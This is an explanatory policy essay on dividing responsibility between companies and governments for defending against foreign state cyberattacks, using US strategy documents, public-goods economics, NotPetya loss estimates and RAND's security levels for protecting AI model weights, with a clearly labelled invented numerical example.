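# Who should defend companies against cyberattacks by foreign states: private and public responsibility, and the case of AI developers

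## State attacks on companies and who is responsible for what today

Foreign governments break into the computers of private companies to spy on them, steal from them or damage them. Security policy has no settled answer to who should defend a company against such an attack or pay for the damage. The split between private and public responsibility is more familiar for physical threats. A company locks its doors and installs an alarm, and its insurer and customers will blame it if it leaves the back door open. But nobody expects a company to own air defences, so if a foreign air force bombs its factory, people will ask why the government did not prevent it.

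A state cyberattack resembles both a burglary and a bombing. The attacker often gets in as a burglar would, through a stolen password, a server that nobody updated, or an employee who opens the wrong attachment, but the attacker is a foreign power. People who look mainly at the method tend to conclude that companies should improve their own security, while those who look at the attacker conclude that defence is the government's job. An air force can shoot down a bomber without entering the factory it is protecting, whereas much of cyber defence happens inside machines that the company owns and the government normally has no right to touch. In the first hours, the company also usually can't tell whether the attacker is a criminal or a state.

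### What sets a state attacker apart

A state attacker is a government's own hackers and spies, or a group working under its direction. The most obvious difference from a criminal is that a state has more money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation, gives some figures. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An FBI director implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its own hackers. These numbers come from leaked documents, budget papers, testimony to Congress and a defector, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

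In RAND's example, a criminal may have to pay $500,000 for a way into a web browser. A state that already employs the people and owns the tools can reuse them, so each further attack costs it far less than that. A company therefore can't rely on being slightly more expensive to attack than other companies, which is roughly how a good lock works against thieves.

States are also patient. Most of their intrusions last for years before anyone notices, according to RAND, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the most ambitious intrusions they knew of had never become public. States' spies can bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, tap a cable or tamper with equipment before delivery. Their hackers are safe at home because a government will not hand over officers who were following its orders. Some governments shelter criminal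 gangs as well, according to the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Heavy spending on security doesn't reliably keep such attackers out. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite it.

Their aims fall under four headings, though one intrusion can serve several of them.

- Espionage is the quiet collection of information. Russia's compromise of SolarWinds, whose software many agencies and companies used to manage their networks, is a well-known case.
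- Theft means taking something of value, such as China's taking of intellectual property or North Korea's of cryptocurrency, which helps to pay for its nuclear programme.
- Sabotage means breaking things. In 2017 Russia aimed the destructive program NotPetya at Ukraine, and it spread across Europe, Asia and the Americas and did billions of dollars of damage.
- Coercion uses an attack, or the threat of one, to change what a company or its government does.

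NotPetya shows why a company's own precautions matter to other people, since many of the attack's victims had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

### Six functions of defence

"Defence" can be divided into six jobs, and an argument that the government should do one of them may fail for another. In the United States, these jobs fall to the company itself and to the government, mainly four federal bodies: the FBI; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

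| Function | What it involves | Who does it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the firm's own network | Updating software, controlling access, vetting staff, watching for intruders, restoring systems | The company, with advice and technical help from CISA |
| Warning and intelligence | Learning that an attack is coming or under way and telling the target | NSA and other intelligence agencies, the FBI, CISA, private security firms |
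| Attribution | Establishing, and sometimes announcing, who did it | The FBI leads, with the intelligence agencies; security firms publish their own findings |
| Disruption | Disabling the attacker's tools or infrastructure | The FBI and Cyber Command, often with help from technology companies |
| Punishment and deterrence | Sanctions, indictments, diplomacy and military action, which should also discourage the next attacker | The federal government |
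| Bearing the loss | Paying for repairs, lost business and harm to others | The company, its insurers, and outsiders whom the attack harms |

The table shows only who does each job now. Whether each is a public good, meaning that it also protects people who never paid for it, is a question for economic theory. The basic arrangement for the aftermath of an attack dates from July 2016, when Barack Obama signed the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents, known as PPD-41. One reason for the directive was confusion about where to turn. Obama's adviser Lisa Monaco said that officials too often heard the question "who do I call for help?", as MeriTalk reported in *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

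PPD-41 divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three kinds of work that happen at the same time. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, identifying who was responsible and looking for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Obama White House gave the FBI this role because serious incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping the victim fix the security flaw and recover, and finding others who may have the same flaw. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, leads on intelligence.

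These lead roles apply to "significant" incidents, meaning those that harm the country's national security, foreign relations or economy, or public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The attacker's identity is not part of the test, so a criminal attack can qualify if it harms enough people. Covert theft from one company by a foreign intelligence service may not qualify unless officials judge that the theft endangers the nation.

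PPD-41 also describes a fourth kind of work: keeping the business running, covering financial losses, dealing with lawsuits and regulators, and talking to the press. A federal agency does this work itself when it is the victim, but when the victim is a private company, the federal government "typically will not play a role". Companies are also not entitled to any particular amount of help with the other three kinds of work, because officials decide how much to do case by case, according to the risk. The directive covers the response to incidents and does not set how much a company should spend on security beforehand.

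This division may not last. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reports that the Trump administration intended to re-examine PPD-41 and the classified rules on who may launch cyber operations, according to four people familiar with the plans.

In practice, the work of governments and companies overlaps more than their formal roles suggest, especially in warning of attacks. The Biden White House acknowledged that private companies' view of attackers is often broader and more detailed than the government's, because security firms and cloud providers monitor so many machines. Spy agencies can supply information that companies lack, such as intercepted foreign communications, but much of it is secret. Officials have to declassify it or give company staff security clearances before the targeted company can use it. Disrupting attackers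 also requires both governments and companies. In 2021, American agencies, foreign partners and private companies together took down Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread malicious software.

### From the 2023 strategy to the 2026 strategy

Presidents use national cyber strategies to set priorities for agencies and to signal what they will ask of Congress. The strategies are not laws and place no duty on any company. The last two strategies differ noticeably on who is responsible for what.

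In 2023 the Biden White House argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden of cybersecurity, and that the "most capable and best-positioned actors" should carry more. It said that protecting data and keeping critical systems reliable "must be the responsibility of the owners and operators", along with the technology firms that supply them. The government would protect its own systems, make sure that private owners protected theirs, and handle diplomacy, intelligence, economic penalties, law enforcement and the disruption of attackers, which only governments can do. The administration wanted binding security rules for critical infrastructure (the sectors that a government formally lists as vital), because voluntary measures had given uneven results and competition could push companies to spend less on security than their rivals. It also wanted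 Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

The White House published its current strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), on 6 March 2026. It says citizens, companies and allies "should not have to fend off" sophisticated military, intelligence and criminal adversaries "alone". Under the strategy, the government will use its full range of defensive and offensive operations and try to defeat attackers before they get into American networks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), noted that the strategy treats cyberspace as a domain of conflict and that responses may extend beyond it. The strategy takes a much lighter tone on companies' own duties. It warns against reducing defence to "a costly checklist" and promises to streamline regulation and "address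 liability", without saying whether liability would increase or decrease.

This stops short of transferring responsibility from companies to the state. The word "alone" leaves open how much help a company can expect, and the text gives no agency a new duty to defend anyone. The strategy calls for a fair distribution of cost and responsibility across the United States and its allies, but it doesn't say how companies and the government should split them. The clearer change is in the demands on companies, because the plans for new security rules and software liability are gone.

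The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six parts mirrored earlier policy and that the promised action plan had not come out with it. Meanwhile, CISA, the agency companies would most often turn to, had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). In *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, Fattahi (2026) saw the main tension as one between larger ambitions and a smaller agency.

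In its 2026 strategy, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, which revived an old argument over "hacking back", where companies attack their attackers. The Congressional Research Service listed questions that had stalled the idea for years, including who would vet the companies, approve targets and be liable for mistakes. The president made the promise more concrete on 12 August 2026 by signing a memorandum that lets participating companies carry out surveillance and disruptive operations under federal direction. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice will run the programme, but many details are still missing (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, 2026). The companies must be American and pass vetting (Robles, *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals*,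 2026).

The targets are foreign criminal organisations. Operations against foreign states remain the government's responsibility, although this distinction could be hard to apply when a state shelters or hires a criminal gang.

Companies are still responsible for ordinary security work. When the FBI released its own new cyber strategy in September 2026, it urged organisations to patch software continuously, according to risk, instead of quarterly (Starks, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, 2026).

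In Britain, companies can get government advice, warnings and help with serious incidents from the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016 and is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. An American company deals with CISA, the FBI and sometimes the NSA. British police still investigate attacks, and companies still run their own networks and bear their own losses. The answer to Monaco's question is therefore simpler in Britain, but the division between private and public duty differs less.

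### Model weights and the five security levels

The companies that train the most capable AI models hold an unusual asset in the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds to users. Producing them takes data, computing power and research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough computing power and know the model's structure, which the files themselves may reveal.

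Stealing a model's weights is cheaper for a state than training its own model, though it still needs the chips to run the stolen one. The developer also can't control how the state uses its copy. A company can monitor customers who use its model over the internet, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't get the copy back. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the state can use it against its next target. Theft isn't a concern for weights that a developer has already published for anyone to download.

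The research ideas behind a model are worth stealing, as are its weights. RAND's July 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that someone can pass these ideas to an outsider in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they form a single large digital object that few people need to copy.

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins and military takeover. It also defines five security levels by what each should stop.

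| Level | Attack that the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who try every door at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
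| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few institutions with state-level infrastructure and dedicated teams for a single target |

Each level includes all the requirements of those below it. The lower levels are largely good practice for any careful technology company, such as multifactor login at SL1 and guarded data centres at SL2. At SL3, the developer must also treat its own staff as a possible threat. Few people may access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult.

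SL4 adds measures that start to interfere with the business, including isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days.

SL5 is the hardest security level to define precisely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known, but nobody can fully test a defence against techniques that only a few agencies have seen.

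The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and combined their estimates of which attackers could do what. The interviewees agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so the scale is least certain at SL4 and SL5, where the question of public responsibility is most pressing. RAND also cautioned that its estimates might understate the threat because so many state operations stay secret.

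SL1 to SL3 correspond to the locks, guards and alarms in the opening comparison. SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against foreign intelligence services, yet the measures in RAND's report are for the AI companies themselves to carry out. The report does not cover what governments might do.

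## Economic theory: which parts of defence are public goods

Whether a company should pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service depends partly on whether those defences are a public good. Economists call a good public if it is both non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning the supplier has no practical way to keep out people who don't pay. Markets supply too little of such goods because everyone can wait for somebody else to buy them. National defence is the textbook example, since an army that deters an invasion protects every resident at once, including those who evade tax.

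Some goods have only one of the two properties. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, so economists call it a club good. A fishing ground at sea is the opposite, because nobody can easily keep boats out and every catch leaves fewer fish. Writers on cybersecurity sometimes confuse the two properties. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026), which argues for a national system of cyber defence modelled on public health, defines a non-excludable good as one where one party's use does not prevent another's, which is a definition of non-rivalry. The distinction matters because much security information is non-rival but excludable, since whoever holds it can withhold it as easily as share it.

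A high cost doesn't make something a public good either. In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued in the Wall Street Journal that the whole country should pay to protect infrastructure companies from foreign malware, as it pays for the military and the weather service. David Henderson replied on Econlib, an economics website, that Feldstein had never shown this protection to be a public good. Henderson saw no difference in principle between it and the guards companies hire against thieves. He added that national defence may be a public good even though some of its inputs, such as soldiers' food, are not.

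Henderson was right about the definition, but his reply did not address Feldstein's best example. In that example, a foreign state plants malware in a city's electricity system and threatens to activate it if the United States defends an ally. Most of the harm would fall on people who don't own the power company. Such external harm can justify public involvement even when the protection itself is a private good.

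### Testing the six functions

The six functions of defence come out differently under the test.

| Function | Does serving one firm leave less for others? | Can the supplier leave out non-payers? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the firm's own network | Yes | Yes | Private, with effects on outsiders |
| Warning and intelligence | Mostly no | Yes, by keeping it secret or selling it | Public after publication, club good before |
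| Attribution | No | Not after an announcement | Public, if the government announces it |
| Disruption | No, unless experts must work on one victim's machines | Hardly | Mostly public |
| Punishment and deterrence | No | Hardly | Public |
| Bearing the loss | Yes | Yes | Private |

Deterrence is the part of defence that best fits the definition of a public good. If a foreign government holds its hackers back because it fears American sanctions, every American company gains, including one that lobbied against the sanctions, and protecting one more company costs nothing extra. The fit is imperfect because a government can promise to retaliate for attacks on power stations but stay silent about attacks on games companies, which leaves them with less protection.

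Public attribution is a public good for a similar reason, and deterrence depends on it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who faces several possible attackers, has only uncertain evidence of which one struck, and wants to avoid retaliating against an innocent country. They found that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do. An uncertain defender tends to blame the most aggressive country, so the others can attack with less fear of punishment. Better evidence about one attack can therefore help companies that were not involved in it. A report that tells only the victim who broke in helps other companies much less.

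Disruption is mostly public too, because removing hijacked computers from the internet protects everybody. Dan Weber, commenting on Henderson's post, pointed out that the cost of removing them depends on how many there are, not on how many people the removal protects.

Compensation for losses is a private good. A dollar that compensates one victim can't compensate another, and an insurer can refuse anyone who hasn't paid the premium. Public help with losses, such as a public backstop for insurers, therefore has to be justified on grounds other than being a public good.

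### Threat information and scarce experts

*Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, a 2011 Hoover Institution essay by Paul Rosenzweig, describes cybersecurity as a bundle of different goods. Rosenzweig, a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, found that only one of them, information about threats and vulnerabilities, was clearly a public good. Firewalls and systems that detect intruders are private goods, which companies buy and sell. He cited evidence from the financial sector that the market supplies such goods adequately.

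Rosenzweig opened with the case of Google, which announced in January 2010 that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China. Google turned to the NSA for help, although big technology companies usually told the government to stay out of the way. Rosenzweig argued that even Google lacked a public good, namely information about the threat to its systems.

Companies often have reason to keep such information to themselves, because disclosing an intrusion risks lawsuits and damage to their reputation and share price, while most of the benefit goes to others who can then watch for the same attacker. The government also faces obstacles to sharing what it knows. Rosenzweig cited a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, in which only 27% of private respondents said they were getting timely and usable warnings from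 the government to a great or moderate extent. He examined the laws that companies blamed for the lack of sharing and thought that most were less restrictive than people supposed. He attributed more of the problem to cautious lawyers, commercial self-interest and official secrecy.

His remedy was a non-profit corporation chartered by Congress, similar to the American Red Cross, that would collect and distribute threat information from both sides. He admitted that it might become a "cyber Fort Knox", a single store of secrets that would be an attractive target for spies.

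*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a reason to prioritise this shared information over private spending. It models an attacker with AI tools and a defender with many systems to protect. As the defender spends more, the attacker gains more from finding ways around the defences, so each extra dollar buys less protection. The attacker gets no advantage from the number of systems if a sign of attack on one helps to detect attacks on all the rest. If it doesn't help at all, the defender's effort can be spread so thin that it has little effect. Detecting a whole campaign requires signals from other companies, which no single company has. Bono therefore argues that companies spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing, but acknowledges that this argument goes beyond the formal model, which has only one defender.

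Unlike government information, a team of government specialists that spends a month in one company's network is unavailable to other companies for that month. Part of the NSA's help to Google was this kind of expert work, evaluating weaknesses in Google's own hardware and software. Rosenzweig's explanation fits that part less well. Pay also limits the supply of government specialists. Tyler Headley, in The National Interest's *Cybersecurity* (2018), noted that they were leaving for much higher salaries at American companies.

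South Korea's internet security agency tried to make scarce expertise go further by setting up a "Cyber Emergency Shelter", a large group of servers with expert staff. Small businesses could route their traffic through it free of charge during attacks that flood a website with requests. Rosenzweig thought the shelter fitted the idea of a public good, assuming it was large enough for everyone who needed it. That assumption may not hold in a major attack, when many businesses would want to use the shelter at once. Once it fills up, it is rival, and somebody has to decide who gets the space. American officials already make such choices when they decide, case by case, how much help a victim should get.

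### A firm's own network and the harm that spreads

When a company protects its own network, most of the equipment and staff time serves that company alone. But as Rosenzweig explained, its choices can also help or harm others. Good security makes attacks more expensive in general and denies the attacker a base for reaching the company's partners. It can also divert the attacker to someone with weaker defences, as a burglar alarm may send the burglar next door.

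The diversion effect means that companies can spend too much as well as too little. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, noted that people who buy goods such as locks and safes without coordinating can together buy more than is useful for society. How far this applies to state attackers depends on what they want. A spy who needs one defence contractor's blueprints won't switch to an unrelated company, but one who wants any leading AI model may well try the next developer.

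Most writers on the subject worry more that companies will spend too little on security. *Fighting Cybersecurity Threats to the Growing Economy*, a White House economic analysis from Donald Trump's first term, described how a company with weak security imposes costs on its customers, employees and business partners. Because the company doesn't pay those costs, it can rationally spend less than would be best for society.

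Russia's NotPetya attack of 2017 is one of the few cases in which this external harm has been measured. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine that the attack hit directly, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Together they reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The study used supply-chain records to find these companies' customers, and conservatively estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

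The study left out companies in Ukraine, and hospitals and government agencies in every country, so the full harm was larger. It found no significant losses among the victims' suppliers or the customers of the victims' customers, so the damage spread only to a limited extent.

One careless company could also endanger careful ones more directly. Microsoft had released a security fix before the attack, but many firms were slow to install updates because they feared breaking their other software. NotPetya could enter an unprotected machine, collect passwords there, and use them to reach machines that had the fix.

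### Why neither side accepts responsibility

Dividing responsibility for defence is also a political problem. For *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (2016), Madeline Carr studied policy documents in the United States and Britain and interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms. Both governments called their partnership with business central to national cybersecurity, but neither had made clear who was responsible for what. Carr concluded that the partners disputed responsibility more than they shared it.

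On the government side, she quoted George W. Bush's 2003 strategy, which said the federal government could not and should not secure the networks of private banks and energy companies. An FBI official had told Congress in 2000 that the government had neither the responsibility nor the expertise to act as the private sector's system administrator. The reasoning is that companies own their networks, know them best and adapt faster than the government.

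The companies accepted responsibility for security "to the point that it is profitable", meaning until preventing a failure costs as much as suffering one. A witness told Congress that industry expected the government to deal with organised crime, terrorists and foreign states. Companies also objected to the expense of meeting a national-security standard and to accepting liability if they failed, especially in litigious America.

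Each position is reasonable on its own. A board that spent far more than its company's own expected losses would have trouble justifying this to shareholders, and a government agency can't easily run a private power company's computers. But together the two positions leave some defence that nobody supplies. Carr argued that partnerships work when the partners share interests or when rules govern them, and that this one had too few shared interests and too few rules. Her interviewees were anonymous and she used them mainly to support what the documents showed, so her evidence is better on official positions than on how individual companies behave. The US government has also changed its language since then, promising in 2026 that companies should not have to fend off sophisticated attackers alone.

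### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows where that gap arises. Suppose a company holds something that a foreign state wants to steal. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and other people $45 billion, and without special precautions the chance of a theft is 20% a year. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year for the company and $10 billion a year for everybody, including the company.

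A company that considers only its own money will buy a protective measure if

*fall in the chance of theft × the company's own loss > cost of the measure*.

For society as a whole, the comparison is the same except that the loss is the full $50 billion.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Worth to the company | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security | $0.3 billion | Falls from 20% to 10% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
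| Advanced security | A further $1 billion | Falls from 10% to 4% | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| State action | Depends on the government | Falls from 4% to 1% | $0.15 billion | $1.5 billion |

The company buys basic security on its own because it pays $0.3 billion for protection worth $0.5 billion to it. Outsiders also benefit, but no subsidy is needed to get the company to buy it.

Advanced security is worth its cost to society but not to the company, which would spend $1 billion to save $0.3 billion. The government could persuade the company to buy it with a subsidy of at least $0.7 billion a year, or order it to. In theory, making the company liable for part of the harm to others would also work. The purchase would break even if the company expected to pay about $11.7 billion of the $45 billion in harm to outsiders. In practice, a company that doesn't have $11.7 billion can go bankrupt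 instead, so liability may have less effect than this calculation suggests.

The last reduction, from 4% to 1%, needs powers that no company can buy, so giving the company more money wouldn't help. These powers might include intercepting a foreign agency's communications, disabling its servers abroad or threatening its government with sanctions. The government should use them if doing so costs less than $1.5 billion a year. It can justify spending more if the same operations protect several companies.

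These results could change if thefts moved to other companies. If the attacking state failed to rob this company and instead stole something equally valuable from a competitor, doing equal harm, advanced security would save society nothing. If half of the prevented thefts moved, the $3 billion benefit would fall to $1.5 billion, which still exceeds the cost. If two-thirds moved, the benefit would only equal the cost. Protecting the competitors too would remove this problem, which is one reason to set a common minimum level of security instead of leaving each company to decide. *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, by Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, models attackers who choose whether an attack is worth mounting, and finds that this behaviour can give a policymaker a role in coordinating minimum spending across firms.

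The company's choice to stop at basic security matches a more general result. In a 2002 model by the economists Gordon and Loeb, which is the starting point of Bono's review of the field, a company should spend at most 1/*e* of its expected loss on security, or about 37%. Here the company's expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the ceiling would be $0.37 billion. Basic security fits under it, but adding advanced security would bring spending to $1.3 billion. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the attacker doesn't respond to the defence. Bono found that a responsive attacker increases the best level of spending, though the increase wouldn't necessarily be enough to justify spending $1.3 billion.

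### Free riding

Companies that could afford deterrence may still not pay for it, because each receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are five companies like the one in the example, and a deterrence programme costing $0.2 billion a year would cut the chance of theft at each by one percentage point. Each company would save $0.05 billion a year, for a total of $0.25 billion. The programme is worth having, but no company would pay $0.2 billion for a benefit of $0.05 billion.

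The five companies could split the bill at $0.04 billion each, and each would come out slightly ahead. But a company could free ride by refusing to contribute, saving its $0.04 billion while still benefiting from the deterrence if the others go on paying. If two drop out, the remaining three must pay about $0.067 billion each, which is more than they gain, and the scheme collapses. A company that is willing to pay its share may also hold back because it expects others to refuse, which Rosenzweig called the assurance problem. Taxes solve both problems by making everyone pay.

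Five companies in one industry might still reach an agreement. Rosenzweig thought voluntary arrangements could work among a few users who care about their reputations, and gave the example of Maine lobstermen, who limit their own catches without a government telling them to. He doubted that such arrangements could work for the internet as a whole. But even if the five companies agreed, they would consider only their own savings of $0.25 billion, so they would turn down any programme costing more than that, although the benefit to society would be $2.5 billion. They also couldn't lawfully impose sanctions or strike a foreign agency's computers, so they would have to persuade a government to do so.

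### Moral hazard

Public help can also lead a company to do less to protect itself. Suppose the government promises to repay 80% of the company's losses from a theft by a foreign state, so that the company stands to lose $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Basic security still halves the chance of theft, but it now saves the company only $0.1 billion a year and costs $0.3 billion, so the company drops it. The chance of theft stays at 20%, outsiders face twice the risk they would with basic security, and the government can expect to pay $0.8 billion a year.

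This is moral hazard, and it depends on how much the government promises to repay and on what conditions. With these numbers, the company would still buy basic security if the government repaid up to 40% of the loss. An 80% promise could also work if the government paid only companies with basic security. Such a company would face average yearly costs of $0.4 billion ($0.3 billion for security and $0.1 billion for its share of losses), compared with $1 billion for a company without basic security.

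A government can produce a similar effect without paying anybody. If its own operations halved the chance of theft from 20% to 10%, and basic security then halved it again to 5%, basic security would be worth only $0.25 billion to the company. Because that is less than its price, the company would not buy it and would rely on the government's protection, even though basic security would still be worth $2.5 billion a year to society. More public defence could therefore make minimum requirements for companies more necessary.

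### "Will not pay" and "cannot do"

The most important distinction in the example is between advanced security, which the company could buy but won't, and state action, which it can't buy at any price. People who argue that cyber defence is a public good often fail to separate them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) claims both that AI developers face state threats no single company can counter and that they need security measures they cannot justify commercially.

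If a company will not pay for a security measure, a government can subsidise it, make the company liable for the resulting harm or require the measure by law. The company's own staff can still do the work. For organisations with weak security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025) recommends letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions, and subsidising security services for organisations without the money or expertise to protect themselves. Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla, in *The Role of the State in the Private-Sector Cybersecurity Challenge*, compare the problem to pollution and favour a mixture of certification, liability and insurance.

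Rosenzweig was more doubtful about regulation. He expected companies to lobby for rules that favoured them, and he thought technology would change before an agency could finish consulting on a rule. He preferred recommended practices with some financial incentives. His concern about outdated rules applies most strongly to those that name particular products or methods. A rule that sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it should go out of date more slowly, and Rosenzweig discussed that option too.

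None of these instruments helps when a company cannot do what is needed. A fine, for example, would not enable a company to read a foreign spy agency's messages. The government has to act itself or let the company use some government powers.

Some of this inability comes from law and could change. Lucas Kello's *Private Sector Cyberweapons* describes a "sovereignty gap". The government can't protect companies against every serious threat, but in the United States, Britain and many other countries it reserves the right to act on computers outside a defender's own network. A company might have the skill to disable an attacker's server and still commit a crime by doing so. Kello considered letting companies use such methods but decided against it because of the risks to the companies, to innocent owners of hijacked machines and to peace between states. The American memorandum of August 2026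 loosens the restriction only for operations against foreign criminals, so a company facing a state still has to rely on the government for such operations.

Some defensive tasks need both the company and the government. An employer can interview a job applicant and check references, but it may have no way of knowing that the applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. The government may know this but not know that the person has applied. In this case the company is willing and partly able to screen applicants, but it lacks access to the government's information.

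### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

A rival approach leaves public goods aside. It is to identify who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, explained it with an old example from law and economics, in which sparks from passing trains sometimes set fire to hay in the fields along a railway. The railway could fit devices that catch the sparks, or the farmers could leave the land beside the track empty.

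The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, it wouldn't matter whom the law made responsible, because the parties would negotiate the cheapest solution. Suppose sparks from a railway's engines burn crops beside the line. If devices to prevent the sparks cost $100,000 and one farmer would lose $5,000 by leaving the land empty, the railway would rather pay the farmer $5,000 than fit the devices. With more than 20 such farmers, the devices would be cheaper. But real bargaining takes time and money, some people know more than others, and many farmers along a line may never organise. Coase's followers therefore advise placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

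Rosenzweig thought that software makers were probably in that position. Millions of users can't inspect the code they buy or negotiate its terms, but the maker can fix a flaw once for all of them. Internet providers might be best placed to stop some malicious traffic. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) also complained that the large organisations that design and run digital systems tend to push the cost of security onto others. This argument would take some of the burden off the company that a state attacks without moving it to the government. For example, if a spy gets in through a flaw in a commercial login system, perhaps the system's maker should pay.

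The rule is hard to apply. Rosenzweig treated the choice of avoider as an empirical question, and he accepted that heavier liability could slow the development of new software enough to outweigh the benefits. In the NotPetya attack, there were several possible avoiders. The attackers got in through Ukrainian accounting software whose maker could have protected it better. Companies could have installed Microsoft's fix. The NSA had developed one of the program's main tools, which a group of hackers leaked in April 2017. It isn't obvious which of them could have prevented the damage most cheaply, and a court would have had to decide after the event.

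Different parties can be responsible for different parts of the risk. In the invented example, the cheapest avoider, and the only realistic one, is the company for basic and advanced security and the government for the last three points of risk. Rosenzweig insisted that power and responsibility go together, and wrote that it would be deeply unjust to make internet providers liable for harmful traffic without giving them the legal authority to stop it. By the same reasoning, a company should not be liable for failing to do what the law reserves for the state, but this does not excuse a company that left known flaws unfixed for months.

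### Paying for both sides

Bill Woodcock questions why companies should face these costs at all. He runs Packet Clearing House, a non-governmental organisation that supports core internet infrastructure. At a security conference in Singapore in 2018, he complained that everyone was spending heavily to repel attacks funded by their own taxes. According to Computer Weekly's *Private sector over-investing against nation-state attacks* (2018), he said his organisation had to build much bigger systems than its service required, and could have served far more places without that expense. He thought other enterprises were over-investing for the same reason.

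Woodcock uses "over-investing" to mean spending more than companies would need to if governments stopped attacking, whereas Kobayashi and Bono use it to mean spending that pushes attacks onto others. But a company that faces a real threat isn't wasting money by defending itself. The point about taxes also needs qualifying, because an American company's taxes don't pay for China's hackers.

But his complaint is strong when a government's own operations endanger the companies it taxes. Merck and FedEx together lost more than $1 billion to NotPetya, Russian malware that used the leaked NSA tool, which American taxpayers had helped to fund. The US government was therefore a source of external harm, and by the cheapest-avoider argument it bears some responsibility for the consequences.

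Woodcock wanted restraint, but he expected little from treaties, because governments sign them and then ignore them. He was instead working with an international commission on norms against attacking the internet's core functions. Even if such norms eventually succeed, someone has to defend companies until then.

### The missing measurements

A government can use theory to decide what to compare, but the answer depends on the size of the losses and on how much each measure lowers the risk. Changing the numbers in the invented example can reverse its conclusions. Advanced security is worthwhile for society only if a theft causes at least about $16.7 billion of total harm. If the harm to outsiders were $5 billion instead of $45 billion, the total would be too low, and the company would be right to refuse the measure even if the government insisted. If outsiders lost four times as much as the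 company, the ratio for NotPetya, they would lose $20 billion and the measure would be worth $1.5 billion a year, still more than it costs. But NotPetya was sabotage, which interrupted deliveries for weeks. Theft does harm in other ways, and the New York study gives no evidence that the ratio would be similar.

How much the spending reduces the risk matters just as much. If an extra $1 billion cut the chance of theft from 10% to 9% instead of to 4%, it would reduce society's expected loss by $0.5 billion, half of what was spent.

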